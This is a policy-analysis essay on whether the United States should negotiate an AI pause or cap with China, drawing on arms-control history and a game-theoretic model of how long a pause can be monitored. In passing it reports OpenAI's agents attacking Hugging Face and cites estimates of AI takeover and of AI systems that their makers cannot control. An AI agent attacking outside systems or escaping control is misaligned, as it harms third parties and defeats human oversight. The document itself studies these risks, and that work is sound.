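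Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than people once feared, and only three of them acquired the weapons after the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect. John F. Kennedy warned in 1960 that 10, 15 or 20 countries might have a nuclear capacity by the end of 1964. He may have meant countries merely able to build a bomb, so the comparison is rough. Besides the treaty, Rosenthal and Stern also credit alliances, sanctions and the occasional use of force. Japan and West Germany, for instance, could rely on American protection. Finke thinks countries accepted such intrusive inspection because they believed nuclear war was an unacceptable risk. Governments have not yet shown a comparable fear of AI.

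### Communications satellites, 1964 to 1973

Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, shared a technology that was commercial from the start. In 1964 the United States was the only non-communist country that could launch communications satellites, and it could expect to stay ahead of Western Europe for years. But it still needed partners, because a satellite link across the Atlantic earns nothing unless someone on the other side builds a ground station and sends calls through it. In Europe, government telephone monopolies decided whether to do so.

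The founding agreements gave the American member, a company called Comsat, about 61% of the shares and votes and guaranteed that it would keep a majority as others joined. Comsat also managed the system. But the European governments had insisted that these terms be temporary, with a review due by 1969, because they wanted more influence and more contracts for their own manufacturers.

The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, tied each member's share to its use of the network and capped any one member at 40% of the votes. The American share fell to about a quarter in the 1980s, by which time Intelsat had more than 100 members. The United States gave up control of a network whose use was growing quickly, and American companies built most of the early satellites. Other members got service almost at once and more influence as their use of the network grew.

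The United States shared its rockets less freely. When France and West Germany built their own communications satellite, Symphonie, the United States would launch it only if they agreed not to run it as a commercial competitor to Intelsat. This strengthened the French case for a European rocket. That rocket, Ariane, first flew in 1979 and soon took much of the commercial launch market. The Soviet Union, which had its own satellites and rockets, stayed out of Intelsat until 1991 and helped set up a rival organisation, Intersputnik.

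### What the cases support

| Case | Lead, and how long people expected it to last | What the leader gave up | What the others received | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naval treaty, 1922 | US ahead in ships being built, if Congress paid; Britain ahead at sea but expecting to fall to third | US: unfinished ships. Britain: first place | Relief from a costly race; for Japan, a freeze on rival bases | Battleship limits held until the mid-1930s; a cruiser race began |
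| Hydrogen-bomb test, 1952 | US ahead by three years, as it turned out; officials did not know | Nothing | No offer | Both countries built hydrogen bombs |
| MIRVs in SALT, 1972 | US ahead by about five years | Nothing on MIRVs | More missile launchers, and freedom to catch up | Soviet MIRVs threatened American missiles |
| Atoms for Peace and the IAEA, 1953–57 | US ahead in fuel and reactors, but expecting knowledge to spread | Secrecy about reactors | Reactors, fuel and training | Inspection became normal; India misused its access |
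| NPT, 1968–70 | Five countries with bombs, expecting more to follow | Little beyond promises | Peaceful technology and fewer armed neighbours | Nine nuclear-armed countries today |
| Intelsat, 1964–73 | US well ahead of Western Europe, for years | Its majority, after nine years | Service, votes and contracts | A global network; Europe built its own rocket |

Leaders tended to agree more readily when they expected to lose their lead, but there are exceptions in both directions. Britain is the clearest example of the pattern. In 1919, when it expected to stay ahead, it would accept only a deal that kept it there, but in 1921 it settled for equality. The fear that more countries would get the bomb also lay behind Atoms for Peace and the NPT. But the United States shared satellites while it was far ahead, because it needed partners, and in 1952 it worried that the Soviet Union was close behind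 and went ahead with its test. A leader that expects to be overtaken can negotiate or hurry, and it will hurry if it doubts that a deal would stop its rival. So a short American lead in AI will not favour an agreement unless Washington also believes it could tell whether China was complying.

Offers of access worked best on countries that wanted reactors or satellite links and could not quickly build their own. The Soviet Union, which could build both, joined the IAEA, where it was itself a supplier, but stayed out of Intelsat. When the leader's closest rival accepted limits on its own forces, it did so mainly because the leader accepted limits too. Japan got the freeze on bases, and Moscow got a limit on American missile defences. These cases suggest that offers of chips and models should attract many of the smaller countries that an AI agreement would need. China, which builds its own models,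 would probably want American restraint as well.

No leader in these cases gave its closest rival the technology behind its own lead. The leader scrapped half-built ships in one case, exported reactors but not bombs in another, and sold satellite service while keeping tight control of its rockets in a third. Plan A, in which American companies would publish their research for Chinese competitors to use, would go well beyond any of these precedents.

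The naval treaty and SALT also moved competition to weapons they did not count, which were cruisers under the naval treaty and warheads under SALT. Hedley Bull, an Oxford political scientist, had warned the SALT negotiators about the naval precedent, according to Goldstein and Maurer. A limit on the number of operations in a training run would similarly push developers to compete on algorithms instead.

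Six cases are too few to establish any of these patterns firmly. The United States was a leader in all six, and four concern nuclear technology. The cases are also a poor sample because they are famous. When a government decides in secret not to negotiate, as Washington nearly always did over the hydrogen bomb, historians may never learn of an alternative. A complete list would probably include many more leaders who continued without limiting or sharing their technology.

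Most of these leads were also in weapons, which cost a government money. In 1921 Harding could give up ships that taxpayers did not want to buy, but an American president would now have to stop companies from building data centres they are eager to pay for. Intelsat is the closest commercial parallel, but the United States gained customers by sharing that technology. It would gain some in AI by admitting allies to a common system. With China, it would have to accept limits on its own companies in exchange for limits on their main competitors. The closest equivalent to Hughes's unfinished battleships would be data centres that neither country has built yet, which become harder to give up as construction proceeds.

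## Deciding whether to negotiate while the lead lasts

The United States could seek an agreement with China now, while it is six to eight months ahead. It could also widen its lead first and negotiate from a stronger position, or wait until China catches up. Few American officials would choose to wait for parity, but China could catch up anyway if talks are slow.

President Trump has shown little interest in holding back at any of these times. In September 2026 he rejected calls to slow AI development, saying that the United States was ahead and that "whoever wins AI wins", as Kumari reports in *AI slow down* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter", according to The New Indian Express's *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*. People who believe this will think almost any concession too great. The case for an agreement depends on doubting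 this belief, either because a lead brings a smaller or less permanent advantage than they suppose, or because the winner might not control what it built.

### Negotiating now

A country that is ahead can slow down for the length of its lead before its rival catches up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, says he thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if developers spent it on alignment, the work of making AI act as its makers intend. In 2023 he saw little point in a pause, because models were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about dangerous ones. He changed his mind because AI now helps build its successors and because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

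The American lead covers only about half of the first year of slowdown that Amodei hopes for. According to Kumari, Amodei accepts that the lead limits how far democracies can slow down. If China agreed to hold back too, both countries could slow down for as long as the agreement lasted.

The lead also gives Washington time to react to cheating. If both countries stopped and China secretly resumed, it would first have to make up the months it was behind, and American companies could restart once somebody noticed. But American companies that broke the agreement would be ahead from the first day, so Beijing would need earlier warning than Washington, and probably more intrusive inspection.

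China may still prefer a cap to losing. In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post for the AI Futures Project, Nick Marsh argues that China has a strong reason to push for a deal if it expects to lose. Anthropic quotes a Chinese cybersecurity analyst who reacted to its Mythos Preview model by writing that China was still sharpening swords while the other side had mounted an automatic Gatling gun. The United States can also offer chips, which will be worth less to Beijing once Chinese factories can make good ones.

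Delay makes any agreement harder to check. Scher and colleagues think that large secret government AI facilities probably don't exist yet, but that governments may build them once they understand what is at stake. There will also be more chips, in more places. And if developers train a dangerous model before the limits take effect, an authority will have to control who runs that model as well as who trains the next one, which is much more intrusive.

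Marsh agrees that delay makes checking harder and suggests that the two governments start by telling each other about their AI progress and letting each other check large data centres, without limiting what either could train. Scher and colleagues would go much further. They accept the loss of the American lead because they consider even a 10% chance of human extinction intolerable. Their conclusion follows if that estimate is roughly right and the agreement would work, but an official who thinks the chance is one in ten thousand will give the lead much more weight.

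The best counterargument is that China may not want the deal. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, told a panel that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA. He said this complicates any talks on cooperation. If China expects to catch up, it has little to gain from a cap that would keep it seven months behind.

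China may also suspect that the whole purpose of an agreement is to keep it behind. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. China's foreign ministry objected to the American-led supply-chain group in similar terms. Chinese officials and state media also say that American chip controls are futile. Anthropic suspects that these statements are meant to influence Washington, since Chinese AI executives complain openly about the chip shortage. If that is right, Beijing's public confidence is a poor guide to what it would accept in private, but American negotiators can't assume that it is bluffing.

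### Promises that have to survive a change in power

Even if both governments preferred a deal today, each would have to ask whether the other would keep it later. The political scientist James Fearon set out this commitment problem in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War destroys things that both sides value, so some settlement should leave both better off than fighting. They may still fight if one side is growing stronger and can't credibly promise not to use its future strength to demand new terms, because the side losing ground then prefers to fight early.

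Robert Powell made the condition more precise in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). Bargaining fails when the shift in power would be larger than what the two sides save by agreeing. The same reasoning also applies to an AI race. Suppose frontier AI is worth 100 to the two countries together if they avoid a race, and an agreement would let China catch up. The numbers below are invented.

| | Race now: US, China | Lost through racing | Race after China draws level: US, China | Most the US could keep in a later deal |
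|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild shared danger | 70, 20 | 10 | 45, 45 | 55 |
| Severe shared danger | 50, 10 | 40 | 30, 30 | 70 |

When the danger is mild, the United States races, even though a split of 75 to 25 would suit both countries today. Once China had caught up, it could get 45 by racing, so it would no longer accept 25. The United States could then keep at most 55, which is less than the 70 it can get by racing now. The agreement fails because China's minimum would rise by 25, from 20 to 45, while the agreement saves only 10.

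When the danger is severe, racing is worth much less to everyone. China's minimum rises by 20 and the agreement saves 40, so the United States can let China catch up and still do better than by racing. A shared danger can solve the commitment problem without any trust if both governments believe the danger is real. If Washington alone believes this, Beijing will see American fear as something to exploit.

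An agreement that preserved the American lead would also expose China to the risk that the United States would stop complying. Suppose China stopped its largest training runs in return for chips to be delivered over three years. If American laboratories found a much better method in the second year, Washington would need Chinese restraint less and could stop the deliveries. China would have lost two years of progress. Small, frequent exchanges reduce this risk because neither side is owed much at any time, but they can't remove it if one discovery could change the balance in a few weeks.

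How much this matters depends on whether one country can win at AI for good. Anthropic rejects the word "race" because it implies a finish line. If there is no finish line, a country can recover from a bad bargain, and a broken promise is harmful but survivable. Trump's and Bessent's remarks suggest they think there is one, which makes every promise harder to believe.

### What inspectors would learn

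Inspection can reduce distrust, but it can also weaken the inspected country. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that an agreement must reveal enough to show that each side is complying, but not so much that the other side gains a military advantage. For some weapons, no level of openness meets both conditions.

If Chinese inspectors read an American company's code to confirm that it is running only permitted training, they may learn the methods that keep the company ahead. But they can't tell what the chips are doing from the electricity bill alone. The leader has more methods to protect, which is one reason Scher and colleagues list leaks among the drawbacks of their own proposal.

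China would also have secrets to protect. David Feith (2026), a former National Security Council official, told a Senate committee that smuggled chips may make up about a third of China's computing power. He cited estimates of 290,000 to 1.6 million smuggled H100-equivalents through 2025. An honest Chinese declaration would have to include these chips, and American prosecutors could use it to find their suppliers. Unless Washington promised an amnesty, China would lose those suppliers before it gained anything from the agreement.

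Civilian use adds another difficulty, the dual-use problem. Its severity depends on how easily outsiders can tell a military use from a civilian one and how much else they learn while checking. A battleship looks nothing like a cargo ship, so governments could enforce the 1922 naval treaty with their own intelligence services, without inspecting each other's shipyards. A nuclear plant is harder to judge from outside, but inspectors who enter one learn little about the rest of the country's army or economy. West German officials worried in 1967 that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, yet they could accept inspection because it mostly exposed nuclear technology. Inspection also let them show Moscow that they weren't building a bomb.

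Anti-satellite weapons were hard to tell apart from civilian spacecraft and hard to inspect without risking exposure of other military systems. When the Carter administration sought a ban in 1978, the Soviet Union kept asking to include the American Space Shuttle, which could in principle interfere with a satellite. The Americans called the Shuttle a civilian craft but struggled to prove it. By 1984 the Reagan administration was telling Congress that nobody could verify a full ban, and that inspections thorough enough to help might reveal too much about other American systems. Further talks in the late 1980s also failed.

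AI looks more like the satellite case than the nuclear one. The New Indian Express points out that a data centre training its own successor looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. Amodei has proposed a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself, modelled on the SALT accords. Under SALT, satellites could count missiles, but nobody has built an instrument that measures how fast an AI system is improving itself. The same data centre may also serve hospitals, banks and the armed forces, so an inspector inside it could learn about all of them.

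This is a strong argument against an agreement on AI in general, but a somewhat weaker one against an agreement on frontier training. The largest training runs happen in a few buildings, and engineers may find ways to show what kind of work the chips are doing without revealing its content. The Institute for Progress wants the American government and industry to start building such tools now. If the tools work, they would change AI's position on both counts. Governments could otherwise agree only on behaviour, such as by promising not to use AI against each other's power grids. That would be easier to monitor but would not prevent an accident inside a laboratory.

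### Extending the lead first

Several influential Americans would tighten export controls before making any concession to China. They disagree about what the extra lead is for.

Anthropic thinks talks on AI safety are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large advantage. It argues that if American and Chinese developers are nearly level, each will feel pressure to release models without proper testing, and governments will hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. In Anthropic's preferred scenario for 2028, China needs until 2029 or 2030 to match new American models. Democracies use that time to write the rules for AI, and Washington gains leverage over Beijing on AI governance and trade.

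The Institute for Progress makes a similar argument and explains in more detail how the lead could grow. Tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment could raise the American advantage in compute from tenfold to more than a hundredfold, which it says would add several months to the current eight-month lead. Blocking distillation might add seven more months, by an industry estimate. In the best case, the lead could exceed two years. American companies could then move some computing power from automated AI research to safety work, and American negotiators would have more to bargain with.

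That total is arithmetically possible. The figures from 80,000 Hours imply a little over three months of lead for each doubling of the compute ratio, so another tenfold increase would add about 11 months and bring the total to 26. But the ratio would take time to grow, because China would keep the chips it already has. If American compute kept growing 3.3-fold a year and China's stopped growing, the ratio would take nearly two years to reach a hundredfold. The Institute also notes that the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have suggested that AI could fully automate AI research by 2028, so a lead built at that speed might not arrive before the danger does.

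The Institute for Progress recommends talking to China and developing verification while tightening controls, rather than relying on the lead alone. Besides the risk of theft, it warns that developers may be getting at least ten times as much out of the same training compute each year, compared with the threefold improvement Scher and colleagues assume. At the faster rate, many developers would soon be able to build models with today's most dangerous capabilities.

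Feith sees the lead as a way to win the AI race. He told the senators that the United States must win it and that computing power is China's main weakness. He also answered the common objection that export controls push China to build its own chips. China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail without comparable American controls, he said, so it would seek independence in chips anyway. His argument about Beijing's intentions is persuasive, but controls can still affect how urgently Chinese companies buy from domestic suppliers.

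Feith's testimony also shows that Washington can't tighten export controls entirely at its own pace. In 2025 the Commerce Department introduced a rule extending its restrictions to companies at least half owned by a firm on its blacklist. Beijing threatened retaliation, and the administration shelved the rule. A strategy of extending the lead assumes that Washington would resist such threats for years.

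Amodei wants the United States to slow AI development while protecting its lead. His plan for dealing with China has four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons up to a full pause. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he also supports restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment for China, better protection against theft, and measures against distillation. The New Indian Express sees an unresolved tension in his asking the United States to slow down and widen its lead at once. The two goals fit together for an American, because a longer lead allows a longer slowdown, but a Chinese official would see them as a request to accept fewer chips now in return for talks later.

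The most ambitious use of a lead is the AI Futures Project's Plan B, "burn the lead". The American government would back a national effort to get at least a year ahead and build the most capable AI that people could still control. It would then use the lead to have that AI work on alignment. It would cooperate with willing projects elsewhere and sabotage the others, including Chinese ones.

The group ranks this below a deal with China. Marsh explains that a race of this kind has no good ending. The United States could impose its will on everyone else, or hand control to AI systems it did not fully trust. China could see either coming and escalate, possibly to war. The two countries could still make a deal, but only after years of hostile chip production, with less reliable information and more at stake.

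He also shows why a larger lead might make a deal less likely. Each side compares an offer with what it would get without an agreement, and a larger lead makes racing look worse to China and better to the United States. This could persuade China to negotiate if it is the reluctant party, but if both countries are already close to agreeing, it could persuade the United States that it no longer needs a deal. Marsh reports that people at the AI Futures Project disagree about whether export controls help, for roughly this reason.

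On the evidence of late 2026, both governments are reluctant to negotiate. McGuire's observation supports the case for extending the lead, because China might bargain more seriously if it lost hope of catching up. But a lead that large would probably also make Washington think it had won. In 1946 the United States had the largest possible lead, a monopoly on atomic weapons, and used it to ask for more. A preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute raises a further doubt. In its model, as The New Indian Express describes it, a follower stops racing to overtake the leader when it grows more afraid of a catastrophe, and cutting its chip supply does not increase that fear.

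Anthropic also doesn't say how long a lead would be enough, or what Washington should then offer. Without an answer, a policy of extending the lead first can turn into never negotiating, because another few months of lead will always look useful.

### Whether rivals would sabotage a bid for dominance

The case for extending the lead assumes that China would tolerate it. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how China would react if the United States gained an overwhelming advantage. Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang gave one answer in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect a country to sabotage any rival that seems about to gain lasting dominance through AI.

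Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A threatened country would start by spying on the rival project. It could then covertly interfere with training, launch cyberattacks on the data centre or its power supply, and in the extreme case bomb the data centre. Unlike the compute-destruction arrangement in Plan A, MAIM requires no agreement. They argue that the threat already exists because data centres are large, fragile targets, and because a rival's superintelligence would endanger a country's survival whether or not its makers could control it.

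If Hendrycks and his co-authors are right, a leader has less to gain from racing, because it can't expect its rivals to let it finish. It might prefer an agreement that lets it continue more slowly without being attacked. To keep anyone from striking by mistake, they want rivals to make their warnings clear, build data centres away from cities and consider mutual inspection, but they don't propose a general halt. They also recommend keeping advanced chips out of dangerous hands and making more of them in the United States.

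Critics doubt that the threat would work. In *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney contrast it with nuclear deterrence, much as Plan A's critic did. They add that a government might not know whether sabotage would stop a rival's project. The damage might also be short-lived, because companies keep copies of their models and the fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build. Replacing thousands of chips could take longer, though.

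Marsh thinks sabotage by the leader would gain much less time than a deal and could plausibly cause a world war. His objection applies at least as well to an attack by the follower, which would be striking a more powerful country.

The threat of sabotage could also drive a leader away from an agreement. An American government that feared sabotage would guard its laboratories more closely, spread its chips over more sites and publish less, all of which would make inspection harder. China, meanwhile, would have reason to strike early, before American AI became good enough to block its cyberattacks. Fearon's problem applies here too, with China as the country whose relative position is weakening.

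The possibility of sabotage is therefore more useful as an argument against trying to extend the lead than as a way to enforce restraint. Washington should expect some resistance if it announces that it wants permanent superiority. But fear of sabotage is unlikely to lead to a treaty unless the treaty would protect against attack in ways that secrecy and stronger defences could not.

### Waiting for parity

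If China caught up, the same limit could apply to both countries, and neither would have to give up a lead or accept second place. Neither would expect the balance to move much in its favour, and both would have similar secrets to protect from the other's inspectors. The United States and the Soviet Union signed their agreements on strategic weapons only after the Soviet Union had built a comparable missile force. China has so far declined to negotiate limits on its much smaller nuclear arsenal, and it may likewise decline to negotiate limits on AI while it is behind.

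But equality in AI might not last long enough to help the two countries reach an agreement. If their models were similar, they could overtake each other with every release, and each would have reason to delay signing until its next model was ready. Their models could also be equally capable while the United States still had several times as much computing power. The two governments would then disagree about whether they were equal, since Beijing would say the United States was still ahead and Washington would say it had already lost its lead.

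Anthropic's warning about a neck-and-neck race also applies here. Just before parity, companies would have the least time for testing, and a government that slowed them down would be taking the largest risk. Scher and colleagues' objection to pausing later is more serious. Parity depends on how quickly China catches up, not on when AI becomes dangerous, so the two countries might reach it with models that should never have been trained. Scher and colleagues also estimate that the next closest developers could catch up in a couple of years, so a pact between the two countries would not hold for long if nobody enforced it elsewhere.

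The best argument for waiting until parity is that the terms would be equal, but Washington could offer equal terms before China catches up. It could propose that both countries disclose their large data centres and test ways of checking them, as Marsh suggests. This would not require either country to say who was ahead, and it would not fix either's position in place. The Institute for Progress supports much of the same preparation, and Anthropic supports talks with Chinese experts about safety, so even people who want a longer lead have little reason to oppose the proposal.

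A cap is different because it would take something valuable from both sides. The theory and the two governments' current statements suggest that they won't accept one until both think the danger is serious, whoever is ahead. Inspection methods should be developed before then. If a serious accident frightened both governments next year, they could agree within days to stop, but each would still need a way to check that the other had stopped.

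## Calculating how long a pause agreement can hold

If both governments did stop, each would want to be sure it could restart before it lost its position to a secret advance by the other. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, calculates how long that would stay possible. He imagines that the leader and the follower both stop improving their best models but continue safety research and keep adding chips. In his main example, they would have reason to keep the agreement for just under 19 months. After that, the burden of enough monitoring to deter cheating would outweigh the value of the pause for each country.

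The gap between the two countries' models would be the same in month 19 as on the first day. But each country would have many more chips by then, so a secret project could close the gap much faster. This is a problem for Plan A, whose full halt is supposed to last five years.

### How a six-month lead buys twelve months

Catch-up time is the number of months the follower would need to match the leader if the leader stopped. It can be longer than the lead, because a follower that learns from the leader has less left to copy as it gets closer.

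Gan divides the follower's progress into its own research and diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader. In the simplest version of his model, own research adds a fixed amount each month, and diffusion closes a fixed share of whatever gap remains. Catch-up time is then

T* = ln(1 + u) / δ

Here T* is the catch-up time in months, and δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. The ratio u compares diffusion with the follower's own research at the moment the leader stops, and ln is the natural logarithm.

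Suppose the follower is six months behind and makes one month of progress every month, 0.8 from diffusion and 0.2 from its own research. Then u is 0.8/0.2, or 4, and δ is 0.8/6, or 0.133 per month. The natural logarithm of 1 + u is 1.61, and dividing it by δ gives 12.1 months for the follower to catch up with a paused leader. If all of the follower's progress came from its own research, it would need only six months.

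The 12-month catch-up time is an assumption, though, and the amount of diffusion is calculated from it. Both the catch-up time and the lead come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which puts the American lead at four to eight months and estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. For both figures to be right, diffusion must supply 94% of Chinese progress if the lead is four months and 58% if it is eight. In Gan's full model, where research also speeds up as the models improve, the share is 81%. Nobody has measured the actual share. Scher and colleagues estimate that China would catch up in around six months, which would imply hardly any diffusion and change the result completely.

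### The price of deterring a breakout

The leader's response window after a breakout is the follower's catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart its own programme. In the main example, the restart time is zero.

Whether a country would try a breakout depends on what it could win. Gan sets the value of survival at 1 and the value of full control over advanced AI at 4. Each country expects half the control if both pause or both race, so it has 1 + 2 = 3 at stake. Gan subtracts 0.8 for developing AI and 0.2 for pausing. The chance of a catastrophe that destroys everything of value is 10% if neither country advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do.

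| Outcome for one country | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| It advances in secret and gets away with it | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It pauses while the other advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, the two countries face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by advancing whatever the other does. If the other pauses, advancing yields 3.2 rather than 2.5, and if the other advances, it yields 1.0 rather than 0.6. Both therefore advance and get 1.0, although both would prefer the 2.5 from both pausing.

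Monitoring makes cheating risky because the other country will restart if it finds out in time, leaving both with 1.0. The threat to restart is believable because the other country would get only 0.6 by waiting. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if it succeeds and 1.0 if it is caught, while a country that complies gets 2.5. With a 32% chance of being caught, cheating also yields 2.5 on average, so a slightly higher chance is enough to deter it.

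The amount of monitoring needed to deter cheating depends on the response window. Gan measures monitoring by how many times a month, on average, it would detect a violation. If that rate is m and the window is w months, the chance of detecting nothing in time is e^(−mw). To deter cheating, m × w must be at least ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. Here 2.2 is the difference in payoff between successful cheating and racing, and 1.5 is the difference between pausing and racing. With a 12-month window, the required rate is 0.0319 a month, or an average of one detection every 31 months.

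Neither country would accept monitoring that costs it more than the 1.5 it gains from the pause. Assuming that a rate of one finding a month costs each country 27, the highest rate either would accept is 1.5/27, or 0.0556 findings a month. Dividing 0.383 by 0.0556 gives a critical window of 6.89 months. If the response window is shorter than that, adequate monitoring costs each country more than it gains from the pause.

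This deterrence is weak, because a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. A defence ministry would probably want better odds, but holding the chance of success to 10% would take about 0.19 findings a month, even with a 12-month window. At the assumed price, that would cost 5.2, more than three times what the pause is worth.

### Why time runs out

In the model, compute doubles every six months, or grows fourfold a year, slightly faster than the 3.3-fold annual growth Stanford HAI reports. Research speed rises with the square root of compute, so the follower's own research capacity doubles every year. The gap between the leader and the follower stays constant during the pause, so the contribution diffusion would make at the start of a breakout stays constant too.

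After a year, the follower's own research could contribute 0.4 instead of 0.2, which would lower the ratio u from 4 to 2. The short formula then gives ln(3)/0.133, or 8.2 months, and Gan's full model gives 8.61 months.

| Month of the pause | Follower's own research | Catch-up time, short formula | Catch-up time, full model | Findings a month needed to deter | Value of the pause after paying for them |
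|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 12.1 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 0.28 | 10.1 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 0.40 | 8.2 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 0.57 | 6.6 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 0.80 | 5.2 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

Racing is worth 1.0, so both countries would still pay for the monitoring at month 18 but not at month 24. Catch-up time falls to the critical 6.89 months at month 18.9 in the full model, or about month 17 by the short formula. Once catch-up time is below that level, monitoring could still deter a breakout, but neither country would think it worth the money.

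If compute doubled every three months, the date would move forward to month 10.9. If the parties stopped adding chips altogether, compute growth would no longer limit how long the agreement could hold. Better methods could still speed up a covert project on old chips, unless the agreement also limited research, as the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues does. Plan A lets chips accumulate, so it would have to delay the date in other ways.

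### Cheaper monitoring, faster response and shared safety research

The date is very sensitive to the price of monitoring and to how quickly a country can restart.

| Cost of monitoring | Restart at once | Restart takes one month | Restart takes two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the main example | Month 31.8 | Month 30.6 | Month 25.4 |
| Main example | Month 18.9 | Month 14.8 | Month 10.9 |
| Double | Never | Never | Never |

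In the main example, each month of delay in restarting shortens the time the agreement can hold by about four months. A delay of at least a month or two seems realistic, since a government would have to believe the finding and decide to act on it. The calculation ends at 31.8 months, the figure in the top row, because the pause is due to last 36 months. If a breakout began after month 31.8, the leader would restart on schedule before it could be overtaken.

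Gan also considers a term that would require the follower to do as much safety research as the leader. In his simulation of a three-year pause, this lowers the chance of catastrophe from 2.3% to 1.6%. He applies the same cut, about a third, to the 10% risk in the payoff table, reducing it to 6.8%. The pause is then worth 2.6 instead of 2.5, the critical window shrinks to 5.44 months, and the agreement can last until month 25.5.

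That probably overstates the benefit, because the simulated risk fell by only 0.7 percentage points, while the risk in the game falls by 3.2. Each point of reduction adds about two months, so taking 0.7 points off the 10% would extend the agreement by about a month and a half. The direction of the effect is more convincing than its size, because safer compliance makes cheating less tempting and lets both sides afford more monitoring. The extra checks would also add to the price of monitoring, and the benefit disappears if they raise it by more than 27%.

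### Why a lead both helps and hurts

Gan compares followers that are all six months behind the leader but make progress in different ways. Those that depend on the leader take longer to catch up than those that do most of their own research.

| Follower's own research speed, relative to the leader's | Diffusion's share of its progress | Catch-up time at the start | Last month of support |
|---|---|---|---|
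| 13% (main example) | 81% | 12.0 months | 18.9 |
| 27% | 61% | 9.1 months | 8.0 |
| 42% | 41% | 7.6 months | 2.5 |
| 71% | None | 6.0 months | Never |
| 100% (equal compute) | None | 4.4 months | Never |

The main example seems to underestimate China's research speed. It assumes that China does research at 13% of the American speed, which under the model's rule is equivalent to having 1.7% of American compute. Estimates of the American lead in compute range from sevenfold to sixteenfold, which would give China between 6% and 14%. With 10% of American compute and equal skill in using it, China's own research would run at about 32% of the American speed. That is between the second and third rows of the table, so an agreement would last between two and a half and eight months. Chinese laboratories may get less out of each chip, but this correction alone could cut the example's 18.9 months by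 more than half.

When the two countries are equally capable, a secret advance immediately puts the country that cheats ahead. If a slight lead is enough to win, no amount of monitoring can deter cheating, so an agreement between equals is possible only if winning requires a large lead. If six months of full-speed progress would be decisive, the agreement can't start, but if it takes 12 months, the agreement can last until month 12.4.

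Cheaper monitoring would matter most to close rivals. At half the assumed price, the critical window is 3.45 months, so a leader could make an agreement even with a follower that had equal compute and was six months behind, which it could not do at the full price.

These results support signing while one country is ahead, but they assume that each side would get half the control in a race. A leader would normally expect more. If the United States expected 55% of the control, China would have 1 + 0.45 × 4 = 2.8 at stake instead of 3. Its payoff from pausing would fall to 2.32 and its payoff from racing to 0.88, but successful cheating would still be worth 3.2, so China would gain less from complying and more from cheating. The critical window would rise to 8.94 months, and the agreement could last only until month 10.8. If the United States expected 60%, the critical window would be 11.15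 months, and the agreement could last only until month 2.9.

Gan varies the catch-up time and the expected share of control separately, but a real lead would probably affect both. Between 50% and 60%, each five-point increase in the American share of control lengthens the required window by about two months. A longer lead therefore helps the agreement only if it adds more to the catch-up time than to the required window. Halving the rate of diffusion, for example through better security in American laboratories, would lengthen China's initial catch-up time by 2.9 months. If it also raised the American share of control from 50% to 57%, almost all of that gain would disappear.

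The leader could cheat as well. The main example assumes that the follower has 12 months to respond throughout the pause, but American chips would be accumulating too. If the follower's response time also shrinks, and 12 months of full-speed progress would give the leader a decisive advantage, the agreement ends at month 12.4 instead of 18.9.

### How far to trust the date

Gan doesn't present month 18.9 as a forecast. He chose the values of survival and control himself, and says no evidence guides them. He also chose the price of monitoring. He took the development speeds and overall risks from the AI Futures Project, which gave a 75% chance of AI takeover at full speed and 40% under strict regulation "for the sake of example".

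The payoffs assume a 40% chance of catastrophe if both countries race from the start, but the simulation built on those risks gives 80%. With the simulation's risks, a race is at first so dangerous that the leader would rather lose its position than restart. Its threat to resume racing is therefore not credible, and no amount of monitoring can deter a breakout. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race more survivable, so an agreement becomes possible at month 6.1. It stops being possible at month 10.4.

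A lower risk of catastrophe doesn't make the agreement last longer. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, a race is still worth avoiding, but the danger doesn't justify much spending on monitoring. Support for the agreement then ends at month 0.1, or at month 5.3 if monitoring costs half as much. In this model, a pause under moderate danger would therefore fail unless monitoring became far cheaper. This is consistent with the argument that a cap has to wait until both governments are seriously worried.

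In the simulation, a 12-month pause leaves a 29% chance of catastrophe if only the leader pauses and 27% if both countries do. The main advantage of a joint pause is that it can last longer, since a leader pausing alone would be overtaken after a year. A 24-month joint pause lowers the risk to 7%, assuming that the first country to reach AI better than top human experts can make its rival's AI safe as well. If the rival continues its own dangerous development, the risk is 79%.

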